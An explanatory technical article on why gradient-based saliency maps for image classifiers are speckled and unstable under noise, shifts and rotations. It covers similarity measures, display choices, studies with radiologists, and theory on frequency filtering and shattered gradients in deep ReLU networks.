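# Noise and instability in gradient-based saliency maps: the effect of small pixel changes, shifts and rotations

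## What a gradient saliency map is and how its stability is measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a picture got a particular score. A saliency map is one attempt to explain a score. It is a second picture, the same size as the first, in which each pixel's brightness represents its importance to the score. Some authors call it an attribution map or a sensitivity map. In a gradient-based map, the importance values come from derivatives.

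These maps have a reputation for being noisy. Many contain speckle, meaning isolated high-scoring pixels scattered over the picture. The speckle can rearrange when the input changes invisibly, shifts by one pixel or rotates by a few degrees, even though the classification stays the same. This rearrangement is a form of instability. Stability is separate from faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model relies on. For example, a program that returned the same bright oval for every photograph would be perfectly stable, but its output would carry no information about any model.

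### From a class score to a heat map

Write x for the image, laid out as one long list of numbers, and S(x) for the classifier's score for one chosen class. The plain gradient map is

M(x) = dS/dx,

the list of partial derivatives of the score, one for each number in x. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to deep networks and justified it by a linear approximation. For a small change δ, S(x + δ) is close to S(x) + M(x)·δ, so an entry of M(x) with a large magnitude marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. S is normally the raw score, before the softmax step that turns all the scores into probabilities. A probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

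For example, a classifier might score four-pixel images with S(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0x₄ + 1. For the image (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 1.0), the score is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 1 = 3.5, and the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and brightening the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2. The fourth pixel is the brightest, but its saliency is zero. Because this model is linear, its gradient and saliency map are the same for every image, and a map can be unstable only if the model's gradient varies between images.

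A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each pixel has three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three, so derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 become 0.7 and the sign is lost. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that losing the sign may do little harm on photographs. The score for "ball" may rise when a white ball on a dark background gets brighter and fall when a dark ball on a bright background does, but the ball matters equally in both images. *SmoothGrad* also caps the most extreme values, for instance at the 99th percentile, because a handful of very high values can otherwise make the rest of the map look black. Rescaling the result to a fixed range gives the heat map.

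### Network parts and related maps

Most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and records a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions, so a stride of two halves the width and height of the output. Pooling replaces each small block of values with its largest value or its average. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Some newer networks, called vision transformers, first cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and convert each patch into one list of numbers.

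Software computes M(x) by backpropagation, which works backwards from the score to the pixels and applies the chain rule at each layer. One pass yields every derivative. A convolution passes the gradient back through a flipped copy of its kernel. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the position that held the largest value. A ReLU passes the gradient back only where its input was positive. For example, if four ReLUs had inputs (2, −1, 3, 1) and receive the gradient (0.4, 1.1, −0.5, 0.2) from the layer above, they pass (0.4, 0, −0.5, 0.2) to the layer below.

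The plain gradient has a known blind spot, saturation: a feature may matter a great deal to the score and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off. Partly for that reason there are many variants. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give compact definitions of the common ones:

- Input times gradient multiplies each pixel value by its derivative, which gives (2.4, −0.2, 0.3, 0) in the four-pixel example.
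- Integrated gradients averages M over the straight path from a baseline image, often plain black, to x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.
- Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way down, so that (0.4, 0, 0, 0.2) would continue in the example above.
- Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, weights each feature map there by its average gradient and adds them up, which gives a coarse, blurry map.

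SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, can sit on top of any of these.

### Two meanings of frequency

Explanations of speckle often refer to "high frequencies", a phrase with two meanings. One concerns spatial frequency, which is how rapidly values change from pixel to neighbouring pixel. Speckle has high spatial frequency, as does a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, where values change as fast as a pixel grid allows. A smooth ramp from black on the left to white on the right has low spatial frequency. Averaging each pixel with its right-hand neighbour turns the checkerboard uniform grey but barely changes the ramp. This averaging is a low-pass filter, an operation that keeps slow variation and removes fast variation.

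Input-space frequency is a property of the model. It describes how rapidly the score S(x + tv) rises and falls as t grows, where x is an image and v is a direction in the space of all possible images. Increasing t gradually changes the whole image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) call this response frequency in *Frequency Principle* and distinguish it from image frequency. Fridovich-Keil (2021) calls it function frequency in *Spectral Bias in Practice*.

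Two toy models show that speckle and instability can occur separately, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. In the first, the score S adds up the pixels with weights +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern. Its signed gradient map is a checkerboard, the highest spatial frequency possible, but because the score is linear, the map is the same for every image. In the second, S = sin(100a) + cos(100b), where a and b are the mean brightness of the left and right halves of the image on a scale from 0 to 1. All pixels within each half have the same derivative, so the map contains no speckle. On a uniform grey image of brightness 0.503, the left half has almost all the saliency. At brightness 0.518, about four steps brighter on the usual 0 to 255 scale, the right half has almost all of it, although the score is about 1 both times.

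Xu and colleagues' principle is that networks tend to fit low frequencies before high ones during training. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that this principle applies to frequencies in the network's response and need not hold for spatial frequencies in the training images. The two kinds of frequency can still be related in practice, since natural photographs consist largely of low spatial frequencies.

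### Noise, worst cases and geometric moves

"A small change to the image" can mean several things, and a map may be stable under some of them but not others. One such change is random noise. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses a simple version as a baseline, in which every pixel goes up or down by a fixed amount ε with equal probability. This tests how a map behaves in a typical direction around x.

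A worst-case test looks for the most damaging direction. In the formulation of Ghorbani and colleagues, a search program seeks the δ that makes the map of x + δ differ as much as possible from the map of x, on condition that no pixel changes by more than ε and that the predicted class stays the same. A successful search proves that a harmful change exists. A failed one proves little, because the program may have missed it. (Searches for changes that alter the class itself are the basis of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on such inputs.)

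Even small shifts and rotations can change pixels by more than a limit of ε allows. Moving a checkerboard of one-pixel black and white squares sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the largest possible amount, yet a viewer still sees the same board. The maps must also be compared differently, because the two maps should match pixel for pixel after noise, but after a shift the second map should match a shifted copy of the first.

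Invariance and equivariance make that precise. Let T be a transformation such as "move everything one pixel to the right". A model is invariant under T if S(Tx) = S(x) for every image: its output stays the same. A map is equivariant if

M(Tx) = T M(x),

so that transforming the image and then computing the map gives the same result as computing the map and then transforming it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, prove that the first property implies the second for the plain gradient, provided that T is orthogonal, which means that its inverse is its transpose. The proof is short. Differentiating both sides of S(Tx) = S(x) by the chain rule gives TᵀM(Tx) = M(x). For an orthogonal T, multiplying both sides by T leaves M(Tx) = T M(x).

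Any reordering of pixels is an orthogonal transformation, including a shift in which pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the other. For a row of four pixels, such shifts leave the score S(x) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₁ unchanged. The image (1, 0, 0, 2) has a score of 2 and a gradient of (2, 1, 2, 1). Shifting the image one place to the right gives (2, 1, 0, 0), which also has a score of 2. Its gradient is (1, 2, 1, 2), which is the original map shifted one place to the right.

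Real tests depart from this ideal in two ways. An ordinary shift loses a strip of pixels at one edge and fills a strip at the other, and a rotation by a few degrees blends neighbouring pixels, so neither is an exact reordering. The proof also requires equal scores for every image, because it differentiates the equality. A classifier that keeps only the same label, or nearly the same score, does not meet this condition, and a faithful map of such a model should not be perfectly equivariant either. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore measure the degree of equivariance by averaging the similarity of M(Tx) and T M(x) over many transformations.

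### Measures of similarity between two maps

Common measures of the similarity between two saliency maps include top-k overlap, Spearman's rank correlation and cosine similarity. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that the two maps have in common. Unrelated maps overlap by chance, with an expected share of k divided by the number of pixels, or roughly 2 percent for k = 1,000 on a map of 224 by 224 pixels. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels in each map by value and correlates the two sets of ranks, giving 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It counts every pixel, including the thousands of dim ones that a viewer would probably ignore. Cosine similarity treats the maps as vectors a and b and computes a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), so the bright pixels have the most influence on the result.

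The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from the study of image quality. It compares two pictures A and B window by window, usually in blocks of 11 by 11 pixels, and averages the results. For each window, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)).

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1, C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009. Two identical windows score 1.

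These measures can give very different results. As an example, we compare map A, which has the six values (1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0), with three other maps, treating the six pixels as a single SSIM window with equal weights.

| Map compared with A | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = (1.0, 0.9, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.66 | −0.10 |
| C = (0.8, 0.7, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
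| D = (0.5, 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.05, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |

Maps A and B have perfect top-2 overlap and maps A and C have none, but by the other measures C is closer to A than B is. The same four pixels are bright in A and C, but their order of brightness differs. Top-2 overlap counts only the brightest two, which in C are the third and fourth brightest in A. Map D is A at half brightness, a difference that affects only SSIM and disappears if the experimenter rescales both maps first.

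SSIM also behaves oddly in ways that matter for speckled maps on a dark background. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that a fine black and white checkerboard scores 0.0036 against a flat mid-grey image and −0.9964 against its own inverse, although each pair can look alike from a normal viewing distance. SSIM also exaggerates differences near black. By its formula, a uniform black image and a uniform image two steps brighter out of 255 score about 0.62, while the same difference near white gives a score of almost exactly 1.

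Stability scores also depend on choices made before the maps are compared. If every derivative changes sign but not magnitude, the cosine similarity is −1 for the signed maps and 1 for their absolute values, which is why Adebayo and colleagues compute rank correlations both ways. For text classifiers, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative rank correlations to zero before averaging, which can only raise the average. A stability score is hard to interpret without the name of the measure, the value of k if the measure uses one, and an account of how signs and scale were handled.

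## What viewers see: scattered pixels, pointillist pictures and display choices

Most people judge a saliency map by looking at it. Smilkov and colleagues show a heavily speckled gradient map for a photograph of a gazelle and remark that such maps seem to correlate with the regions containing the labelled object. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at".

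Seeing an animal in the speckle is good evidence that bright pixels are denser there than elsewhere. But a single map can't show whether the same pixels would be bright if the photograph were changed too slightly for a person to notice. The animal's outline also doesn't show that the model relies on the animal, since a map can take that shape for other reasons.

### Dots that merge at a distance

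Georges Seurat's pointillist paintings are a useful comparison. He painted with small dots of almost pure colour, which blend in the eye when the viewer stands back, as *Non-photorealistic image processing* (Sparavigna and Marazzato, 2009) explains. Distance acts as a low-pass filter. The eye cannot separate details much less than one arc minute apart, and from three metres away that angle spans about 0.9 millimetres, or three to four pixels on an ordinary monitor. The viewer sees the average of everything within a spot of that size, so single dots disappear but gradual changes in their density remain visible.

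Each dot in a saliency map marks a pixel with a large derivative, whereas Seurat placed each dot in his paintings to form the figure. A change to the image too small to see may move the dots in the map, but the figure can remain recognizable even if nearly all of them move.

For example, take a map of 224 by 224 pixels and display only the top 1 percent, which is 502 pixels. Suppose that 60 percent of them lie on an object that fills 20 percent of the image. That puts 301 dots on about 10,035 pixels, a density of 3 percent, and 201 dots on the other 40,141 pixels, a density of 0.5 percent. A sixfold difference in density is easy to see, so a shape appears. Now redraw the dots at random with the same two densities. The expected number of pixels lit in both pictures is

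10,035 × 0.03² + 40,141 × 0.005² ≈ 9 + 1 = 10,

or about 2 percent of the dots. Unrelated maps would share 1 percent by chance, so by top-k overlap these two are almost unrelated, yet the viewer sees the same shape in both.

Averaging explains how both results can be true. If we divide each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and assume, for simplicity, that the object covers whole blocks, a block on the object holds 7.7 dots on average and a block elsewhere holds 1.3. The correlation between the two pictures is only 0.01 for individual pixels but 0.72 for dots per block.

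The redrawing is an extreme case, and real dots may move less. Artists did something similar on purpose for *Diptychs of human and machine perceptions* (2020), sampling points from a gradient map as if it were a probability density and building new pictures from them. The redrawing still suggests how much detail a viewer can safely read into a speckled map. The animal as a whole appears reliably in both drawings. An ear that covers 100 pixels gets three dots on average, but about one redrawing in five gives it one dot or none. A viewer who compares the ears in a single pair of maps could easily see a difference that is due to chance. Some overlap measures give credit for near misses for this reason.

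### Shapes that come from the photograph

Photographers usually keep the subject in focus and let the background blur, so most of the sharp edges in a picture lie on the subject. A program that marked the 502 pixels with the greatest contrast to their neighbours would therefore draw the animal too, without using a classifier. Faint noise would hardly change which pixels it marked, so the drawing would look right and pass a stability test.

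Input times gradient can produce such a shape through multiplication alone. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their product with the gradient is zero whatever the gradient is. Even if the gradient values were random, every dot would still fall on the digit.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, mention partial recovery of the input as a known weakness of some saliency methods. They suggest that such weaknesses may arise because researchers often evaluate the methods by visual inspection alone. They also use visual inspection to argue that their own maps are sharper and keep closer to the object, though they add two quantitative tests. Scrambling the model's weights and checking whether the map changes can help detect partial recovery of the input, because a map that only traces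 the input's edges would look much the same afterward. Inspecting the map more closely does not help.

### Single pixels and groups of pixels

A saliency map whose derivatives are all correct can still mislead viewers about regions, because a region can matter a great deal even when none of its pixels matters alone. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a bicycle remains recognisable when any one pixel is missing, but is much harder to recognise without a whole wheel.

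A toy model shows how saturation can cause this. Suppose a wheel consists of 100 pixels of brightness 1, their total brightness is s, and the score is S = min(1, s/50). With the whole wheel visible, s is 100 and S is 1. Blacking out one pixel lowers s to 99 but leaves S at 1. The derivative for every wheel pixel is zero, so the wheel is black in the gradient map, even though blacking out the whole wheel would lower S to 0.

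Viewers can also make the opposite error and read too much into a dense patch of dots. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed that positive and negative values often sit next to each other on either side of an edge, probably because the network detects edges. Two such neighbours with derivatives of 0.4 and −0.4 both look bright in a map of magnitudes. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 changes the score by 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, whereas brightening the first and darkening the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.08. When the eye blends the dots in the map, it averages the magnitudes, but the model's response to a brighter patch depends on the signed sum. A dense patch therefore shows that the score is sensitive to many individual pixels there, but gives little indication of how it would respond if the patch changed as a whole.

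Srinivas and Fleuret also prove a more general limit. No saliency map can meet two conditions for every piecewise linear model: that the map depends only on the linear function the network computes near the image, and that the map and the image together are enough to recover the score. This is because a linear function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, but a map has only D values. For example, the models S = 3x₁ + x₂ and S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5 have the same gradient everywhere but different scores. To address this, they propose scoring the network's internal units as well as its pixels. A unit in a convolutional layer responds to a patch of the image, so its score applies to a group of pixels.

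### How display settings change the picture

How attribution values are converted into an image also affects what people see. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a photograph of a fireboat and an integrated gradients map for the label "fireboat". They scaled the positive values linearly, with the largest set to the full brightness of 255. The resulting picture highlighted the water jets on the left of the boat, but not the jets on the right or the boat itself. It looked much like a picture of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7 percent of the total attribution.

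The cause is a long tail of small values. Across 63 images and three methods, about 150,000 pixels out of roughly a million had to be visible to cover 80 percent of the attribution. In the fireboat map, the pixels needed to reach 75 percent included some that were 25 times fainter than the brightest one. On a linear scale, those pixels get a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which looks black.

Clipping addresses this by capping the extreme values. A cap at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio in the fireboat map from 25 to 5, which raised the faint pixels to a brightness of about 50 and made them visible. But the cap also removes all differences within the top 1 percent, so clipping can hide instability. For example, the maps A = (1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0) and C = (0.8, 0.7, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0) have no top-2 overlap, but they become identical when both are clipped at 0.7.

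Sundararajan and colleagues also cleaned up the speckle with two standard image-processing operations. Closing fills small holes between bright pixels, and opening removes bright specks smaller than a chosen size. The order matters for a dotted map. In the 502-dot example, nearly four in five of the dots on the object have no lit neighbour, so opening alone would erase almost everything. Closing with a large enough window first joins the dense dots on the object into a patch, and opening then deletes most of the sparse dots elsewhere. The result looks like a solid detection, although the model and its derivatives are unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that cleaning makes the picture less faithful if the model really relies on a noise-like texture, and that a display tuned to show what people expect encourages confirmation bias.

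Their user study measured how much such choices matter to experts. Five ophthalmologists took part, and two of them judged each retinal photograph. Each doctor first graded the photograph for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina. They then saw two displays of the same integrated gradients map side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

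On 87 images, the doctors preferred the plain linear display to a clipped one by about two to one. They more often faulted the plain display for missing important features and the clipped display for highlighting irrelevant ones. On 51 other comparisons, they preferred outlines drawn around the main regions to the clipped display, again by about two to one. When they did not prefer the outlines, missing features were a reason in 31 of 36 cases. Both displays in a pair came from the same numbers, so the differences in judged quality came entirely from how the numbers were drawn. The study recorded preferences and did not test whether any display improved diagnosis.

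Looking at a saliency map can also reveal features for which nobody would have thought to compute an overlap score in advance. In one retinal example, the clipped display highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph, which has no connection with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that certain camera makes may have contributed a disproportionate share of some types of case, so that the network learned to use the notch. The map alone cannot show whether the network uses it, because a notch is also a sharp edge and the map might highlight it for that reason. Covering the notch and scoring the photograph again would be a direct test.

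Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found similar display effects when people answered a simpler question, whether a map matches an object in the picture. Showing the maps as black-and-white masks, contour lines or heat maps significantly affected participants' judgements. Participants were more willing to accept a map that spilled over the object than one that covered too little of it, and more willing to accept maps whose values were nearly all high or low. The study used Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth and coarse, so it does not directly measure reactions to speckle. But it suggests that viewers will approve of a method that turns speckle into solid blobs partly because of how its maps look.

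### Medical images and their readers

Researchers have studied doctors more closely than any other users. In *Evaluating Explainability*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four properties of an explanation: stability (which they call consistency), faithfulness (which they call fidelity), plausibility to an expert, and usefulness for the task. A radiologist who looks at one heat map and finds it sensible has judged its plausibility.

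A saliency map can look plausible without reflecting how the classifier works. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested how well eight saliency methods located collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best method, XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, reached 0.224. A single fixed picture, the average of all the expert markings in the training and validation data, reached 0.142 and matched or beat most of the methods, even though it is the same for every patient and contains no information about any classifier.

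Arun and colleagues also tested whether maps of the same X-ray agree between separately trained networks. They used SSIM to compare maps from two networks of the same design, then from two of different designs. For reference, they made the same comparisons with networks trained to locate the abnormality.

| Average SSIM between maps | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Location networks (reference) | 0.976 | 0.802 |
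| Same design, best method | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Same design, worst method | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Different designs, best method | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Different designs, worst method | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

In this test the image stays fixed and the model changes, so the low scores are not direct evidence of instability under small changes to the image. Two networks may reach the same diagnosis from different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. The pixel-level methods may also score badly partly because SSIM falls when dots move, even if a viewer would not notice the difference.

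SmoothGrad ranked last in the study by Arun and colleagues but first in a newer study of heart recordings, *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026). Arends and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses and correlated the maps across the ten. SmoothGrad had the highest average correlation, 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, had the lowest, 0.29. The two studies used different data, networks and measures, any of which could explain SmoothGrad's change in rank. Arends and colleagues criticise the habit of trusting explanations that "look right" on a few examples, but they also relied on visual judgement when they adjusted the settings of several methods until further changes made no visible difference. They note that no objective rule for choosing these settings exists yet.

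Studies of how maps affect doctors' decisions are less common. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of medical imaging research, found that only 10 studies, or 8 percent, included validation by people. Results so far are mixed. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports a simulation in which 220 physicians tended to trust a diagnosis more quickly when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray, whether or not the advice was accurate.

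Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, found a benefit from heat maps. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI advice. When they saw the advice before making their own decision, they followed the wrong advice in 36.1 percent of cases without heat maps and, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, in 17.8 percent with Grad-CAM heat maps. The session with heat maps always came last, so practice may explain part of the drop. The researchers altered the recommendations, so the result does not show how doctors respond to unstable maps.

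Viewers do not always approve of smooth maps either. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists examined saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease and complained of highlights that were "very broad and generic" or off target. Five fully distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared noisy and cleaner maps more directly by having 65 graduate students rate plain gradient maps from differently trained networks.

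In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether radiologists could spot an X-ray that had been altered to corrupt its saliency map or its diagnosis. Two radiologists trained on 150 labelled pairs of X-rays and then tried to pick the altered image in 270 new pairs. The more experienced one was right in 121 pairs (44.8 percent) and the other in 63 (23.3 percent). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot. The first score is consistent with this, since guessing would give about 135 correct answers, but the second is too low to be due to chance. If the second radiologist had to choose one image in every pair, they could see a difference between the images but usually mistook the altered one for the original.

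## Theory: why the gradient can change sharply when the output barely does

An X-ray altered too slightly for a radiologist to see can get a very different saliency map, even when the software computes every derivative correctly. This is possible because a function's slope can change far more than its value. One input is enough to show it. Let

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x).

The output never departs from x by more than 0.01, so a graph of f from 0 to 1 looks like a straight line. The slope is

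f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x),

which ranges from −9 to 11. At x = 0 the slope is 11. At x = π/1000, or about 0.003, it is −9, although the output has risen by only 0.003. If x is the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that step is smaller than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

### How differentiation weights frequencies

The derivative of a·sin(kx) is ak·cos(kx), so differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency k. The ripple in f has a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1000, so it changes the slope by as much as 10 in either direction, while the straight part of f contributes only 1. Frequency here means how rapidly f oscillates as its input changes.

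Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, apply this idea to saliency maps. They treat a map as the average gradient over randomly perturbed copies of an image. With no perturbation this is the plain gradient map, and with Gaussian noise it is SmoothGrad. Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves, turns the average into

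E[∇f] = ∫ i2πω f̂(ω) p̂(ω) dω.

Here ω is the number of waves per unit of brightness, so k = 2πω. The Fourier transform f̂ gives the strength of each wave in the model's output, and p̂ is the transform of the noise distribution. Two theorems follow:

- The gradient is a high-pass filter. The factor ω is small for slow waves and grows without limit for fast ones.
- Perturbation is a low-pass filter. The transform p̂ approaches zero at high frequencies, because noise that spans many rises and falls of a wave averages them out.

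Taking the gradient and averaging it over noisy copies of the input together act as a band-pass filter, which favours a middle range of frequencies. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a wave of frequency k gets the weight k·exp(−σ²k²/2), which is zero at k = 0, peaks at k = 1/σ and then falls towards zero. The noise setting therefore determines which frequencies stand out in the map. With σ = 0.1 the peak is at k = 10, and halving σ moves it to k = 20.

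As a result, changing only the noise setting can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose the score is S = sin(5x₁) + sin(20x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of two pixels measured from mid-grey, and the image is uniform mid-grey, (0, 0).

| Noise σ | Saliency of pixel 1 | Saliency of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.007 |

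Pixel 2 ranks higher until σ reaches about 0.086, and pixel 1 ranks higher above that. The image and the model are the same in every row, and each row is a correct average. Mehrpanah and colleagues state this kind of reversal as a proposition about a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging. They also show that the sign of a pixel's value in integrated gradients can depend on how far the path extends, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that the pixel is evidence against the class.

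Their formula for the squared variant is doubtful, however. It gives a similar band, ω²·exp(−8π²σ²ω²), in which fast waves vanish as the noise grows. But squared slopes are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged. For the single wave sin(kx), the squared slope averages about k²/2 under wide noise, while the formula gives almost zero. The band-pass result is sound for ordinary averaging, which is enough to produce the reversal in the table.

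Mehrpanah and colleagues also assume that the relevant Fourier transforms exist and that the network responds linearly to the distribution of perturbed images. They call the second assumption strong and rely on the noise staying close to the image. The low-pass theorem also requires noise with a continuous distribution. If a pixel instead goes up or down by exactly ε with equal probability, the transform of the noise distribution is cos(kε). Its magnitude repeatedly returns to 1 as k grows, so some very fast waves pass through unweakened.

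The theorems also describe the filter but don't show how strong the fast waves in a real network are. All frequencies contribute equally to the slope if the heights of the waves fall in proportion to 1/k, while the slow waves contribute most if the heights fall in proportion to 1/k². Training may help keep the fast waves weak, since networks tend to fit low frequencies first.

A confident prediction also doesn't guarantee a consistent map. Mehrpanah and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the unperturbed map with maps at many noise levels for 1,000 photographs. They found no clear relation between inconsistency and the model's uncertainty about the class.

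### Jumps in ReLU networks

ReLUs put sharp bends in a network's score, and describing those bends requires high-frequency waves. For a given image, each ReLU is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as none of them switches, a network of convolutions and ReLUs is a chain of weighted sums, so its score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. All images with the same on/off pattern form a region. The score is continuous across the boundary between neighbouring regions, but its slope usually differs on each side, so the gradient jumps there. Max pooling adds similar boundaries where a different position in a block takes over as the one with the largest value.

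Two pixels and one ReLU are enough for an example. The score

S = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

equals the brightness of the brighter pixel. Its gradient is (1, 0) when pixel 1 is brighter and (0, 1) when pixel 2 is. Now take an image with brightness levels 128 and 127 out of 255 and swap them. Each pixel changes by a single level and the score is 128/255 both times, but all the saliency moves from the first pixel to the second.

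*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small ReLU network that has two inputs. Nearby points on opposite sides of a ridge in the score have gradients that point in different directions, while nearby points on an even slope have similar gradients. Integrated gradients can also change at a ridge, because the straight paths from the baseline to two neighbouring points may run along different sides of it.

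Small changes cross boundaries more often when the boundaries are packed more densely around real images. The number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, but that number alone doesn't determine how far a photograph is from the nearest boundary or how much the gradient jumps there. A map could still be fairly steady with many boundaries if the jumps are tiny.

### Depth and shattered gradients

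In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradients at different inputs are related. They began with random-weight networks that had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per hidden layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the slope followed a random walk as the input increased. The slope here is the sum of the weights of the ReLUs that are on. As the input grows, ReLUs switch on one at a time and each adds a small random amount, so neighbouring inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slope looked like white noise, in which one value carries no information about the next.

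By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that the same paths contribute to both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the ReLUs in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. So half of the ReLUs that are on for one input are also on for the other, and each layer halves the correlation.

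In residual networks, the correlation between gradients at different inputs decays more slowly because each layer adds its input to its output through a skip connection, which passes the gradient through for every input. Each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2, with one term from the skip connection and the other from the ReLUs. It multiplies the covariance by 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, so the correlation falls to 3/4 of its previous value with each layer.

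Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard average and spread, slows the decay in residual networks much further. The rate of decay then also depends on r, a factor that scales down what each layer adds to the skip connection.

| Network with random weights | Correlation after L layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
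| Residual, batch normalisation, r = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, r = 0.1 | roughly 10/√L in very deep networks | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues checked the pattern in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, using batches of 256 small photographs. The similarities between the gradients of different photographs faded quickly with depth in plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in residual networks.

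The analysis has two limits when applied to saliency maps. It covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also compares inputs that share only half of their active ReLUs, while an image and a nearly identical copy would probably share far more. The path count gives a rough estimate for such a pair. If 99 percent of the ReLUs that are active for the image are also active for the copy in every layer, the correlation between their gradients in a plain network with L layers is 0.99^L. That is 0.61 after 50 layers and 0.37 after 100, so even rare switches can lower the correlation considerably in a deep network.

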